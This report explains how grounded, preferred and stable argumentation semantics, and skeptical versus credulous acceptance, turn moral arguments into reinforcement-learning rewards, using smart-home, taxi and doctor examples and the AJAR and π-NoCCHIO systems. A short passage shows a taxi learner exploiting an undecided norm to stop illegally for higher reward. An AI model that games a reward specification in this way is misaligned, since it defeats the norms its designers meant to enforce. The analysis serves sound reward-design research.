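# Skeptical and credulous acceptance of moral arguments as a source of training reward

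## Background: rewards, attack graphs and three rules of acceptance

Researchers in formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, represent a dispute as a set of arguments with attacks between them, and use the pattern of attacks to work out which arguments a reasoner may accept. Some of them use the result to train machines. The dispute then contains arguments for and against what a machine has just done, and the machine's reward depends on which arguments are accepted. Researchers call a rule for deciding which arguments to accept a semantics, and the standard ones are grounded, preferred and stable semantics. These give the same result for many disputes, but different results when moral arguments attack each other and nothing breaks the tie. In those cases, the choice of semantics can change the machine's reward and the conduct it learns.

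### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a program that acts) learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some *state*, the situation as the agent perceives it. It picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on machines that follow norms, describes this in the usual way, as a Markov decision process. Such a process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R$.

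A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximizes only the reward for its next action.

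Q-learning is a common way to find such a policy. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it nudges the estimate towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls the size of each update. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$ in the current state. The update uses only the reward's numerical value, not the designer's reasons for it, so a mistake in the reward function becomes a mistake in the policy.

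For many tasks, a designer can write the reward as a formula, such as ten points for a delivery and minus five for a collision. This is harder when the reward should track whether an act was morally acceptable, because norms have exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. The people with a stake in the machine's behaviour may also disagree about which norms apply.

Alcaraz describes two older families of approaches. In the top-down family, designers write norms in a formal logic and the machine reasons about its duties from them. This reasoning is transparent but works poorly in large and uncertain environments. In the bottom-up family, the machine learns from data or from penalties, which works well in such environments, but nobody can say with confidence what it has learned. Computing rewards from arguments combines the two approaches. In AJAR, a system that Alcaraz developed with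 colleagues, the learner acts and a set of "judges" then evaluates the resulting state. Each judge is responsible for one moral value. It selects the arguments that apply in that state, works out which of them survive, and converts the survivors into a number that is combined with the ordinary task reward. For a judge concerned with the environment, the argument "high gas emissions" might count against the act, while "not often activated" counts neither for nor against it and is used only to defeat the emissions argument.

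This lets a designer trace a low reward to a particular argument and add exceptions as further arguments, without rewriting the formula. The stakeholders also don't need to agree on an ethical theory beforehand. Voting wouldn't require that agreement either, but Alcaraz points out that voters who each judge the case separately never hear the one relevant argument that might have changed their minds. However, somebody has to supply the arguments and the attacks. Alcaraz regards handcrafting them as a serious limit on scale, and devotes a good part of the thesis to an algorithm that extracts arguments from data.

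### The smart-home case

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a machine that takes moral advice from several stakeholders at once. One of its examples is small but has just enough conflict to distinguish the rules of acceptance. A family home with cameras and air-quality sensors detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a jurisdiction where possession is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert only the adults, or alert both the adults and the police.

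The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Liao and colleagues do not want to settle the matter by majority poll, nor by always ranking the law above the manufacturer or the user above the regulator. They treat each stakeholder as a source of arguments, and the case produces five:

- **A** (parents): do not alert the police. The child's smoking is bad behaviour, bad behaviour means telling the parents, and once the parents know, the police should stay out of it.
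- **B** (law): alert the police. A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and illegal behaviour calls for the police.
- **C** (manufacturer): do not alert the police. The company should do good to its customers, which means not reporting them unless the law requires it.
- **D** (child): if the use is medical, one should not infer from the smoking that it is illegal.
- **E**: the use is recreational, since an observation shows that it is not medical.

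B's conclusion contradicts those of A and C, so B attacks both and both attack B. D attacks only B's step from "smoking" to "illegal", not the claim about smoking or the rule about calling the police. E, which no argument attacks, attacks D by contradicting the assumption on which D rests. That makes six attacks: A on B, B on A, C on B, B on C, D on B, and E on D.

The home in this case chooses an action by reasoning, without learning. A designer could train a learner by letting the surviving arguments set the reward for alerting the police. B would count for alerting them, A and C against, and D and E neither way.

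### Attack graphs and defence

The formal theory comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung wanted to make precise an old saying about quarrels, "The one who has the last word laughs best". The theory starts from an *attack graph*, which Dung calls an argumentation framework, consisting of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which argument attacks which. It uses no other information about the arguments, so who put an argument forward, how plausible it is and how many people share it matter only if they change the attacks.

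Four definitions build on one another. Take any set S of arguments from the graph.

- S is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. (Dung's own phrase is that the argument is "acceptable with respect to" S.)
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
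- S is *complete* if it is admissible and also contains every argument that it defends.

An admissible set is a position that someone could hold in a debate without contradicting themselves or leaving an objection unanswered. A complete set is an admissible set that also includes every argument that person can defend.

The smart home example has five arguments and therefore 32 possible sets, 14 of which are conflict-free. The set {A, D} is conflict-free but not admissible, because E attacks D and nothing attacks E. The set {B} is not admissible either, because A, C and D all attack B, and B attacks only A and C in return. Adding E, which attacks D, gives the admissible set {B, E}. The other admissible sets are {E}, {A, C, E} and six more, including the empty set.

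Only three of those nine sets are complete: {E}, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. Every complete set must contain E because E needs no defence. The set {A, E} is not complete because A attacks B, C's only attacker, so the set defends C but does not contain it.

### Grounded, preferred and stable semantics

Each semantics defines certain sets of arguments as *extensions*, meaning that a reasoner may accept all the arguments in the set together. The three rules differ in which sets count as extensions.

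**Grounded semantics** accepts only unattacked arguments and those that can be defended, step by step, starting from them. F(S) denotes the set of all arguments that S defends. The empty set defends exactly the arguments that nothing attacks, so the first application of F gives those arguments. Each further application adds any arguments that the current set defends, until nothing new appears. In a finite graph this process always stops, and the final set is the *grounded extension*. Dung proves that it is the smallest complete set. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, though it may be empty.

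In the smart home example, the first round gives F(∅) = {E}. The second round adds nothing. A and C are each attacked only by B, which E does not attack. B is attacked by A, C and D, and of these E attacks only D. So F({E}) = {E}, and the grounded extension is {E}. The home may therefore accept only E, the argument that the use was recreational.

**Preferred semantics** accepts each admissible set that cannot be enlarged without becoming inadmissible. Every graph has at least one such set, called a *preferred extension*, because the empty set is always admissible and Dung shows that every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension. The smart home graph has two. One is {B, E}, which cannot include A, C or D because B conflicts with all three. The other is {A, C, E}, to which neither B nor D can be added. Liao and colleagues report the same two extensions, then choose between them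 by ranking the values behind the arguments.

"Largest" here refers to containment, not the number of members. {A, C, E} has three members and {B, E} has two, but neither contains the other, so both count as largest. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (Young, 2020), which gives Dung's proofs in full, warns against confusing the two senses. Its example has the same graph as the core of the smart-home dispute, with one argument in mutual attack with two others. If the neighbours, the school and the grandparents all added arguments against calling the police, each in mutual attack with B, {A, C, E} would grow and {B, E} would remain a preferred extension.

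Under **stable semantics**, a set of arguments is accepted if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. Such a set is called a *stable extension*, and it leaves no argument undecided. {B, E} is stable because B attacks A and C, and E attacks D. {A, C, E} is also stable because A attacks B, and E attacks D. {E} is not stable because it does not attack A, B or C. The stable extensions here are therefore the same as the preferred ones.

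Every stable extension is also a preferred extension. A stable extension has no internal conflicts and attacks every argument outside it, so it defends all its members, and adding any other argument would create a conflict. A preferred extension need not be stable, however. Dung's counterexample is a graph with a single argument that attacks itself. The empty set is the only admissible set and is therefore preferred, but it does not attack the argument outside it, so the graph has no stable extension. Stable semantics is the only one of the three rules under which a graph can have no extension, not even an empty one.

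Every stable extension is preferred, every preferred extension is complete, every complete extension is admissible, and every admissible set is conflict-free. The smart home example has 2 stable extensions, 2 preferred extensions, 3 complete extensions, 9 admissible sets and 14 conflict-free sets. The grounded extension is a subset of every complete extension, and therefore of every preferred and stable extension.

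*Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a handbook chapter by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, gives each argument one of three labels. An argument is "in" if the extension contains it, "out" if a member of the extension attacks it, and "undecided" otherwise. Under the grounded extension of the smart home, E is in, D is out, and A, B and C are undecided. Under either preferred extension, no argument is undecided. The chapter describes the same difference for two arguments that attack each other. A rule that must return one extension can abstain by returning the empty set, while a rule that allows several can return one for each way of resolving the conflict.

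### Skeptical and credulous acceptance

Suppose the designer of the smart home has settled on preferred semantics and now wants to know whether the home should accept B. The semantics alone does not settle that, because B is in one extension and missing from the other. Baroni and colleagues treat the status of a single argument as a further and distinct step, which comes after someone has found the extensions. The usual options are two:

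- *Skeptical acceptance*: an argument counts if it is in every extension.
- *Credulous acceptance*: an argument counts if it is in at least one extension.

| Semantics | Extensions | Skeptically accepted | Credulously accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | {E} | E | E |
| Preferred | {B, E} and {A, C, E} | E | A, B, C, E |
| Stable | {B, E} and {A, C, E} | E | A, B, C, E |

The second choice makes no difference for grounded semantics, because there is only one extension and any argument in it is in every extension. Under preferred and stable semantics, skeptical acceptance in this case leaves no argument for or against calling the police, while credulous acceptance admits all three. The credulously accepted arguments do not form a coherent position, because A and B attack each other and never appear in the same extension.

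Papers use "skeptical" and "credulous" inconsistently. Dung calls grounded semantics "skeptical" and preferred semantics "credulous", which conflates the two choices. Liao and colleagues use "credulously acceptable" for arguments in some but *not* all extensions, which would exclude E. The table follows the more common usage, in which any skeptically accepted argument is also credulously accepted, as long as at least one extension exists.

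That proviso matters only for stable semantics, and the sources disagree about what to do when no stable extension exists. Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues (2019) report on a contest between programs that evaluate attack graphs in *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models*. They count every argument as skeptically accepted in this case, because a claim about all extensions is trivially true when there are none. Young counts no argument as skeptically accepted. Both conventions are defensible as bookkeeping, but they give opposite results to anyone who computes a reward from skeptical acceptance.

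When a stable extension exists, all the combinations can be ordered by how much they accept. An argument in the grounded extension is in every preferred extension. An argument in every preferred extension is in every stable one, since stable extensions are preferred. An argument in every stable extension is in at least one stable extension, and therefore in at least one preferred extension. So grounded semantics accepts the fewest arguments, and credulous acceptance under preferred semantics accepts the most.

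The combinations also differ in how much computation they need. A program can find the grounded extension in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph. Gaggl and colleagues list credulous acceptance as NP-complete under both preferred and stable semantics, so no program can decide it in polynomial time for every graph unless P = NP. Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of hard problems. These differences are unnoticeable with five arguments, but they matter when a program recomputes the reward after every action, over a large graph and through millions of training steps.

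### When the choice makes no difference

Dung proves that the three semantics agree on every *well-founded* graph, one with no endless chain in which each new argument attacks the one before it. A finite graph is well-founded exactly when it has no cycles, meaning that no path of attacks leads back to its starting point. Young points out that such a graph therefore has exactly one extension, which is complete, grounded, preferred and stable.

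The proof shows that disagreement can only come from cycles. Let G be the grounded extension, and suppose some argument *x* is undecided, meaning that it is not in G and G does not attack it. Since G does not defend *x*, some attacker *y* of *x* is not attacked by G. Nor is *y* in G, or else G would attack *x*. So *y* is also undecided, and by the same reasoning it has an undecided attacker, which has another, and so on. In a finite graph this chain must eventually return to an argument it has already visited, which makes a cycle. If there are no cycles, then, G attacks every argument outside it and is therefore stable. Every complete extension contains G, and none can add an argument that G attacks, so G is the only extension.

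A small change to the smart home example illustrates this. If the legal argument overrides the other two, B attacks A and C but they no longer attack B, so the graph has no cycles. E is in and D is out. B has then lost its only remaining attacker, so B is in and A and C are out. All three rules return {B, E}, and skeptical and credulous acceptance agree because there is only one extension.

The three rules disagree only when a cycle remains unresolved after the unattacked arguments have defeated the arguments they attack, so a cycle is necessary for disagreement but not sufficient. If we delete E from the original attacks, so that nobody has refuted the claim of medical use, B is still in mutual attack with A and C. But D is now unattacked and defeats B, so A and C can be accepted too, and all three rules return {A, C, D}. Young makes the same point with the example that opens Dung's paper,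 in which two negotiators accuse each other of withholding recognition until one adds an accusation that the other leaves unanswered.

Cycles also allow an argument that is not itself accepted to change which other arguments are. In *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, Kampik and Nieves (2019) compare attack graphs with the economist's ideal of a consistent chooser, whose ranking of the existing options should not change when a new option is added and rejected. They prove that the semantics in Dung's paper violate this ideal, and they trace the violations to new arguments that create cycles, whether even or odd in length. The smart home example shows the same problem. With only B, D and E in the graph, the grounded extension is {B, E}, and the home may accept that it should call the police. Adding the parents' argument A, in mutual attack with B, shrinks the grounded extension to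 {E}. B is no longer accepted, although A is not accepted either and the relations among the older arguments have not changed. If the reward depends on B, it changes too.

Real moral disputes are full of mutual attacks, so a designer can't assume that the rules will agree. Alcaraz notes that grounded semantics may lead to undesired behaviour in graphs with cycles, mutual attacks or self-attacks, and recommends preferred semantics or something similar for such graphs. In the smart home, following that advice replaces {E} with two extensions that give opposite instructions about the police, but the learner still needs a single number as its reward.

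## Turning accepted arguments into a number

AJAR, the system of learner and judges described above, goes from arguments to a reward in five steps. *AJAR* (2023), by Alcaraz, Boissier, Chaput and Leturc, applies them to a smart grid, where the learners must distribute energy responsibly. After each action, every judge carries out the first four steps for its own moral value:

1. Activate. A program describes the situation, meaning the state and the action just taken, as a list of properties. Each argument comes with a test on those properties. "The agent has a comfort greater than 90%", for example, is active only if the comfort value exceeds 0.9. The judge drops every argument that fails its test.
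2. Accept. The judge computes the grounded extension of the graph that remains.
3. Count. It counts the accepted arguments that the act was moral (*pros*) and the accepted arguments that it was not (*cons*). Neutral arguments, which serve only to defeat others, do not count.
4. Score. A *judgment function* turns the two counts into a number.

In the fifth step, an aggregation function combines the judges' scores with the reward for the ordinary task. *Argumentation-based reward functions*, a guide from ethicsai, the project that publishes AJAR's code, has one judge each for affordability, environmental sustainability, inclusiveness and security of supply. Averaging the four scores gives a single number for learners that need one.

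### Five formulas and their neutral values

Alcaraz gives the following judgment function, but leaves the final choice to the designer:

$$J = \begin{cases} \dfrac{pros}{pros + cons} & \text{if } pros + cons > 0 \\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 1/2 in the second line is the *neutral value*, the reward when the judge accepts no argument for or against the act. Either no such argument was active, or several were and the attacks kept them all out of the extension. The first line also gives 1/2 when the judge accepts equally many arguments on each side. The learner receives the same number in all these cases, so it can't distinguish an act with no active arguments from a disputed one.

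The published code counts "alive" arguments, but its documentation uses that word in two senses. In ethicsai's *ajar.argument.Argument*, an argument is alive if it passes its activation test. In the guide, an argument under attack from a live one "must be defended by another to stay alive", which describes acceptance. If the judge counted all active arguments in the smart-home case, it would find one pro for alerting the police (B) and two cons (A and C). The reward would then be 1/3 under every semantics, and the attacks would not affect it. The second sense is evidently intended. According to ethicsai's *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, the judgment function transforms the grounded extension into a reward, and Chaput (2026), in *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés*, writes the formulas as counts over the grounded extension.

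ethicsai's *Source code for ajar.judgment* defines five judgment functions. The formula above is named "simple" there, and "ratio" refers to a different formula. In the table, $p$ and $c$ are the numbers of accepted pros and cons, $P$ and $C$ are the total numbers of pros and cons, and $M$ is the largest value of $p + c$ so far in the run. The last three columns apply each formula to alerting the police, with $M = 2$.

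| Name in the code | Formula | Neither side accepted | B accepted | A and C accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | $p/(p+c)$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| diff | $p/P - c/C$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ratio | $(p^2 - c^2)/M$ | 0 | 1/2 | −2 |
| grad | $1/2 + p/2P - c/2C$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| offset | $\min(1, (1+p)/(1+c))$ | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The offset formula adds 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. When no arguments are accepted, it gives $\min(1, 1/1) = 1$, the full reward. Under grounded semantics, the home would therefore earn as much for calling the police during an unresolved dispute as if the dispute had been settled in favour of the legal argument. Any act earns 1 as long as the accepted cons do not outnumber the accepted pros, so an argument in favour of an act can raise the reward only by offsetting an objection.

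The ratio formula has a different problem, because its running maximum $M$ makes the reward depend on earlier results. If B is the only argument accepted, the reward is 1 while $M$ is 1, and falls to 1/2 once some other situation has produced two accepted arguments. The neutral value also changes, from 1/2 to 0, once the run has produced its first accepted argument. The code stores $M$ on the function itself, so all judges that use this formula in the same program share one maximum, even if they judge different moral values. Q-learning assumes, when it estimates an action's value, that the reward for a given step stays the same, and this formula breaks that assumption at least until $M$ stops growing.

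The grad formula gives sensible results on the police case, but the code returns 1/2 whenever one side has no arguments. A judge whose graph contains only objections and their rebuttals would therefore return 1/2 for every act, however bad.

A reward of 1/2 or 0 that the designer intends as neutral can still encourage or discourage an action, because the learner compares that action's reward with the rewards for the alternatives. A reward of 1/2 for calling the police discourages the call if telling only the parents earns 1, but encourages it if every alternative earns 0.

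Nobody has derived any of these formulas from a principle. Chaput describes the counting methods as ad hoc and plans to replace them with a graded semantics, which gives each argument a degree of strength, whereas the rules in this report only accept an argument or not. In an earlier paper, *Using argumentation to design reward functions*, Chaput (2023) argued that lawyers, users and moral philosophers would find an attack graph easier to discuss than a mathematical formula, but left open which kind of argumentation framework suits moral values best.

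### When there are several extensions

All five formulas expect one set of accepted arguments, but preferred semantics gives two in the smart-home case. Under the simple formula, {B, E} gives a reward of 1 for alerting the police and {A, C, E} gives 0. The designer needs a further rule to get from there to one number, and there are at least four candidates:

| Rule | Procedure | Reward for alerting the police |
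|---|---|---|
| Intersect, then score | Keep only arguments that are in every extension, and score those | 1/2 |
| Worst score | Score each extension and take the lowest result | 0 |
| Best score | Score each extension and take the highest result | 1 |
| Mean score | Score each extension and take the average | 1/2 |

These figures follow from the definitions and were not measured on a trained system. The intersection contains only E, which is neutral, so the judge defaults to the neutral value.

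Intersecting the extensions is skeptical about arguments, while taking the worst score is skeptical about the verdict, because it gives a high reward only if the act scores well in every extension. Taking the best score is credulous about the verdict. A designer could also be credulous about arguments by counting every argument that is in at least one extension. This gives one pro and two cons, so a score of 1/3, which no single extension gives.

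Intersecting and averaging agree here only because there is one extension on each side. Suppose the parents and the manufacturer both oppose the call but reject each other's reasoning, so that A and C also attack each other. The preferred extensions are then {B, E}, {A, E} and {C, E}, with scores of 1, 0 and 0. The mean drops to 1/3, while intersecting still gives 1/2. Strangely, a disagreement among an act's opponents lowers its reward under averaging, because averaging counts the ways of resolving the dispute regardless of how plausible each one is.

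The reward also depends on the judgment function. Under the offset formula, the original two extensions score 1 and 1/3. Taking the worst score gives a reward of 1/3, the mean gives 2/3, and the best gives 1. Intersecting the extensions before scoring also gives 1, so skeptical acceptance can produce the highest reward available even though it sounds cautious.

### A penalty for breaking an accepted norm

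Alcaraz's thesis contains a second pattern, in an architecture called π-NoCCHIO. The norm itself becomes an argument, and the stakeholders dispute whether it applies. For each norm, the program collects the relevant arguments from a model of each stakeholder, merges them into one graph and computes an extension. It then returns

$$j = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the agent does not comply and the norm is in the extension} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

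The thesis illustrates this with a self-driving taxi that has stopped on a city road, beside an almost empty car park. The norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's argument "the vehicle is a taxi" attacks the norm, because taxis need to let passengers in and out. But the law's argument "there is a parking spot near" attacks the company's argument, and nothing attacks it in turn. The grounded extension therefore contains the norm, and the taxi gets −1. (A designer who cares more about some norms than others can replace the −1 with minus the norm's weight.)

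Unlike AJAR, which adds the penalty to the task reward, this system estimates expected task reward and expected violations separately. Alcaraz worries that if the task reward has no upper bound, it may become large enough to make a violation worthwhile. The learner therefore first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest task reward among them. In the thesis's example, stopping on the road for a customer is worth 100 with one violation, driving to the parking spot at 50 km/h is worth 60 with none, and driving there at 70 km/h is worth 80 with one, so the taxi drives there at 50 km/h.

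If the extension leaves the norm undecided, the program applies a preference order over the stakeholders. If two arguments attack each other and some stakeholder behind the first outranks every stakeholder behind the second, the program deletes the second argument's attack. If the norm is still undecided, the program treats it as rejected and the penalty is 0.

That last step can change the taxi's behavior, as a small change to the case shows. Suppose the taxi argument also attacks the parking argument, and the same stakeholder put forward both, so the preference order ranks neither above the other. The grounded extension is now empty and the norm is undecided. Stopping on the road no longer counts as a violation, so the taxi stops there to get the 100 points.

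Alcaraz recommends the grounded extension for this architecture because it is always unique and a program can compute it in polynomial time. Other semantics would work in principle if the designer has a way to decide whether the norm is accepted, such as requiring it to be in every preferred extension. The recommendation conflicts with the thesis's own warning about cycles unless the graphs have none, as in the taxi experiments. By Dung's theorem, every semantics would have produced the same penalties in those experiments, so they are not evidence for choosing one semantics over another.

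### Skepticism about prohibitions and about excuses

The thesis's rule penalizes the agent if the norm is accepted. A designer could just as naturally penalize non-compliance unless an excuse is accepted. When the excuse "the vehicle is a taxi" is the norm's only attacker and no argument is undecided, the two rules agree, because the norm is in exactly when the excuse is out.

Skeptical and credulous acceptance give different results in the modified taxi case, where the excuse and the parking argument attack each other. One preferred extension contains only the excuse, and the other contains the parking argument and the norm.

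| Rule | Skeptical acceptance | Credulous acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize if the norm is accepted | 0 | −1 |
| Penalize unless the excuse is accepted | −1 | 0 |

Under skeptical acceptance, a disputed argument doesn't count. This makes the reward lenient if its formula refers to the prohibition and strict if it refers to the excuse, so a designer who asks for "skeptical acceptance" has not yet chosen between leniency and strictness. A designer who tests the system only on settled cases would never notice the difference. Grounded semantics gives the same results as the skeptical column, because it accepts neither argument.

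Scoring each extension before combining the scores removes the problem in this example. Both rules give 0 in the extension with the excuse and −1 in the extension with the norm, so the worst score is −1, the best is 0 and the mean is −1/2 under either rule. This works because each extension settles the status of both arguments. It can fail when a preferred extension leaves them undecided.

The choice between skeptical and credulous acceptance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Credulous acceptance, the more lenient option, seems reasonable for a taxi that might wrongly stop on a quiet street, since that does little harm. It seems much less reasonable for a smart home that might report a teenager to the police.

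### The cost of a reward at every step

For finite graphs, the full set of standard complexity results is:

| Semantics | Credulous acceptance | Skeptical acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial time | the same question |
| Preferred | NP-complete | $\Pi_2^p$-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

To confirm that some preferred extension contains an argument, a program needs only one admissible set that contains it, because every admissible set is part of a preferred extension. Finding such a set can take a long time, but checking it is quick. Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder because refuting it requires a preferred extension without the argument. Even checking that a given set is preferred is difficult, since the program must rule out every larger admissible set. This extra difficulty is reflected in the problem's complexity class, $\Pi_2^p$.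 It disappears under stable semantics, where a program can easily check whether a set attacks every argument outside it.

*Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (Xu and Luo, 2026) shows a similar gap in infinite graphs where each argument has finitely many attackers. For grounded semantics, a program can eventually confirm that an argument is accepted, but may run forever if it isn't. For credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, a program can eventually confirm a rejection but not an acceptance. Limiting each argument to finitely many attackers does not help in the same way with skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, where Xu and Luo's bound is a much higher class, whose definition quantifies over infinite sets. Reward graphs are finite, so this result does not directly apply to training, but it suggests that skeptical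 preferred acceptance is inherently difficult.

The grounded extension is quick to compute in practice. Alcaraz reports an average of 6 milliseconds for a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, in Python on an ordinary laptop processor. But the taxi experiments ran for two million learning steps, and a run took about ten minutes with graphs of at most four arguments. At 6 milliseconds per step, a single large graph would add three hours and twenty minutes, and the program needs one graph for every norm.

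The rules for several extensions can take far more computation, since the number of preferred extensions may grow exponentially. Twenty separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments have $2^{20}$ preferred extensions, or about a million. A program that listed and scored all of them after each action would be far too slow, although a good solver can often avoid listing them. The reward depends only on which arguments are active and, for a norm, on whether the agent complied, so a program can also store results and reuse them when the same combination comes up again. The arguments are also needed only for training. In π-NoCCHIO the operator can remove the stakeholder models from the finished system and reconnect them later, for example to investigate an accident.

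### Whether the reward expresses moral reasons

So far the number has been an engineering device. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) consider whether it also means anything morally, using the part of philosophy that studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" in general. They point out that rewards, unlike rightness, come in degrees, so a reward can't be a verdict that an act is right or wrong. It could still express a *reason*, which counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right. On this reading, a positive reward for an action in some state is a reason to take it, and a negative reward is a reason against it.

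Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with this. There are usually several reasons for and against the same act, but the learner receives only one number. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, so they should not be treated merely as quantities that can always be added up. Interpreting the reward as an amount of goodness has the same problem, because an act can be good in one respect and bad in another.

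AJAR is not among the systems Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, but the arguments in its graphs look much more like reasons than its rewards do. The fit is imperfect, though, because an attack graph has no obvious way to represent a reason that is outweighed but still counts. Knoks and Slavkovik use the familiar case of someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child. The child's life outweighs the promise, but the promise is still a reason, which is why an apology seems due afterwards. If the argument about the child attacks the argument about the promise, the judge accepts only the argument about the child, and the rescue earns 1 under the simple formula, as if there had been no promise. If neither argument attacks the other, the judge accepts both, and the rescue earns 1/2.

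According to Knoks and Slavkovik, using a separate reward function for each value would partly solve both problems. AJAR keeps the values separate until its last step, when it combines the judges' scores with each other and with the task reward. Knoks and Slavkovik criticize another system for similarly mixing moral penalties with task rewards, because this leaves it without a separate moral standard for judging actions right or wrong. π-NoCCHIO keeps violations separate from the task reward.

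Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, lists the merging among AJAR's limitations because it hides dilemmas. In one example, three actions have estimated values of (3, 4, 3.5, 3), (1, 2, 3.5, 3) and (5, 3, 2.5, 3) on four moral values. The second action is never better than the first, so it can be discarded. The first and third are a real dilemma because each is better than the other on some values, yet both average 3.375. A learner that receives only the average would rank them equally.

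Ranking the values instead of averaging them would break the tie, but Knoks and Slavkovik object that a fixed ranking makes one value more important than another in every situation, while most philosophers think the order can change with the circumstances. Chaput proposes keeping the scores separate, asking the user to choose when a dilemma comes up, and reusing that answer only in similar situations.

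## Formal results on unresolved moral conflict

The smallest unresolved moral conflict has two arguments. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who will die without it. The conclusion of argument X is that the doctor should treat the first patient, and the conclusion of argument Y is that the doctor should treat the second. The doctor can't treat both with one dose, so X and Y attack each other, and no other argument favours either patient.

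The grounded extension is empty, so both arguments are undecided. There are two preferred extensions, {X} and {Y}, and both are also stable. Neither argument is therefore skeptically accepted, but both are credulously accepted. With ten patients and ten arguments that all attack each other, the grounded extension is still empty and there are ten preferred extensions, each containing one argument.

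The doctor could also give the dose to nobody. The grounded extension contains no argument for any of the three options, so it does not distinguish treating a patient from wasting the drug. In both preferred extensions, the doctor treats someone. This could mean that the doctor has two obligations and cannot avoid breaking one, or that the doctor has a single obligation to treat one patient or the other. Philosophers have debated this for decades in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

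### Two obligations or one

Let $p$ stand for treating the first patient and $q$ for treating the second, and let $O(p)$ mean that the doctor ought to bring about $p$. Since $p \wedge q$ is impossible, these four claims cannot all be true:

1. $O(p)$.
2. $O(q)$.
3. If $O(p)$ and $O(q)$, then $O(p \wedge q)$. Logicians call this *agglomeration*.
4. Nobody ought to do the impossible ("ought implies can").

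The first three imply an obligation to treat both patients, which the fourth rules out. John Horty's *Reasoning with Moral Conflicts* (2003) describes two ways to avoid the contradiction.

The *conflict account* goes back to Bas van Fraassen's *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973). It keeps both obligations and only restricts agglomeration, because ordinary moral reasoning often combines obligations. In van Fraassen's example, someone who must honour their father or their mother, and must not honour their mother, must honour their father. But if any two obligations could be combined, $O(p)$ and $O(\neg p)$ would give an obligation to bring about a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies everything, the agent would be obliged to do everything. The solution is to combine only obligations that the agent can fulfil together. One collects the obligations into the largest jointly satisfiable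 sets and applies credulous acceptance, counting an act as obligatory if it follows from at least one set. Horty develops this connection between moral conflict and credulous acceptance in default logic, a logic of rules with exceptions, where these sets are called extensions.

The *disjunctive account* keeps agglomeration and denies that $O(p)$ and $O(q)$ are both true. An act is obligatory only if it follows from every set. Here $p \vee q$ follows from both sets, so the doctor ought to treat one patient or the other, and has no more specific obligation. Brink (1994) defends this view in *Moral conflict and its structure*, where $p$ and $q$ are each obligatory only *prima facie*, meaning that each would be an obligation if nothing opposed it. Brink accepts that some conflicts are insoluble, but denies that they are dilemmas, because only the disjunctive obligation remains once everything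 is considered.

The best argument for the conflict account is that a doctor who treats the first patient still seems to owe the second patient's family something, at least an explanation and perhaps an apology. Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that regret in such cases is hard to understand if the second obligation simply disappeared. A defender of the disjunctive account can reply that people reasonably regret bad outcomes they were not wrong to cause, and that a defeated *prima facie* obligation can create a new duty to explain. This reply is convincing for the doctor as described, but less so if the doctor had promised the dose to both patients, since one of them has then been wronged. Even then, a defender could say that the wrong was making the second promise rather than breaking it.

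On the other side, the disjunctive account gives better guidance because it allows the doctor to do everything morality requires, while the conflict account implies that the doctor fails whatever they do. Its opponents can reply that obligations are also standards for judging conduct, and that a theory should count a failure as a failure even if it was unavoidable. They can also say that the conflict account is consistent with "ought implies can", because the doctor can fulfil each obligation separately.

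An attack graph represents the conflict account more easily than the disjunctive one. Under credulous acceptance, X and Y both count, which matches $O(p)$ and $O(q)$. Under skeptical acceptance, neither counts, and the disjunctive obligation is also missing because the graph has no argument for "treat one or the other". To recover it, a program would have to compare the conclusions of the extensions instead of their arguments, as in the problem of floating conclusions. This still would not help the smart home decide about the police, because "alert the police or do not alert them" is true whatever the home does. The disjunctive account gives guidance only when it excludes a third option, such as wasting the dose.

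### Dilemmas and ignorance

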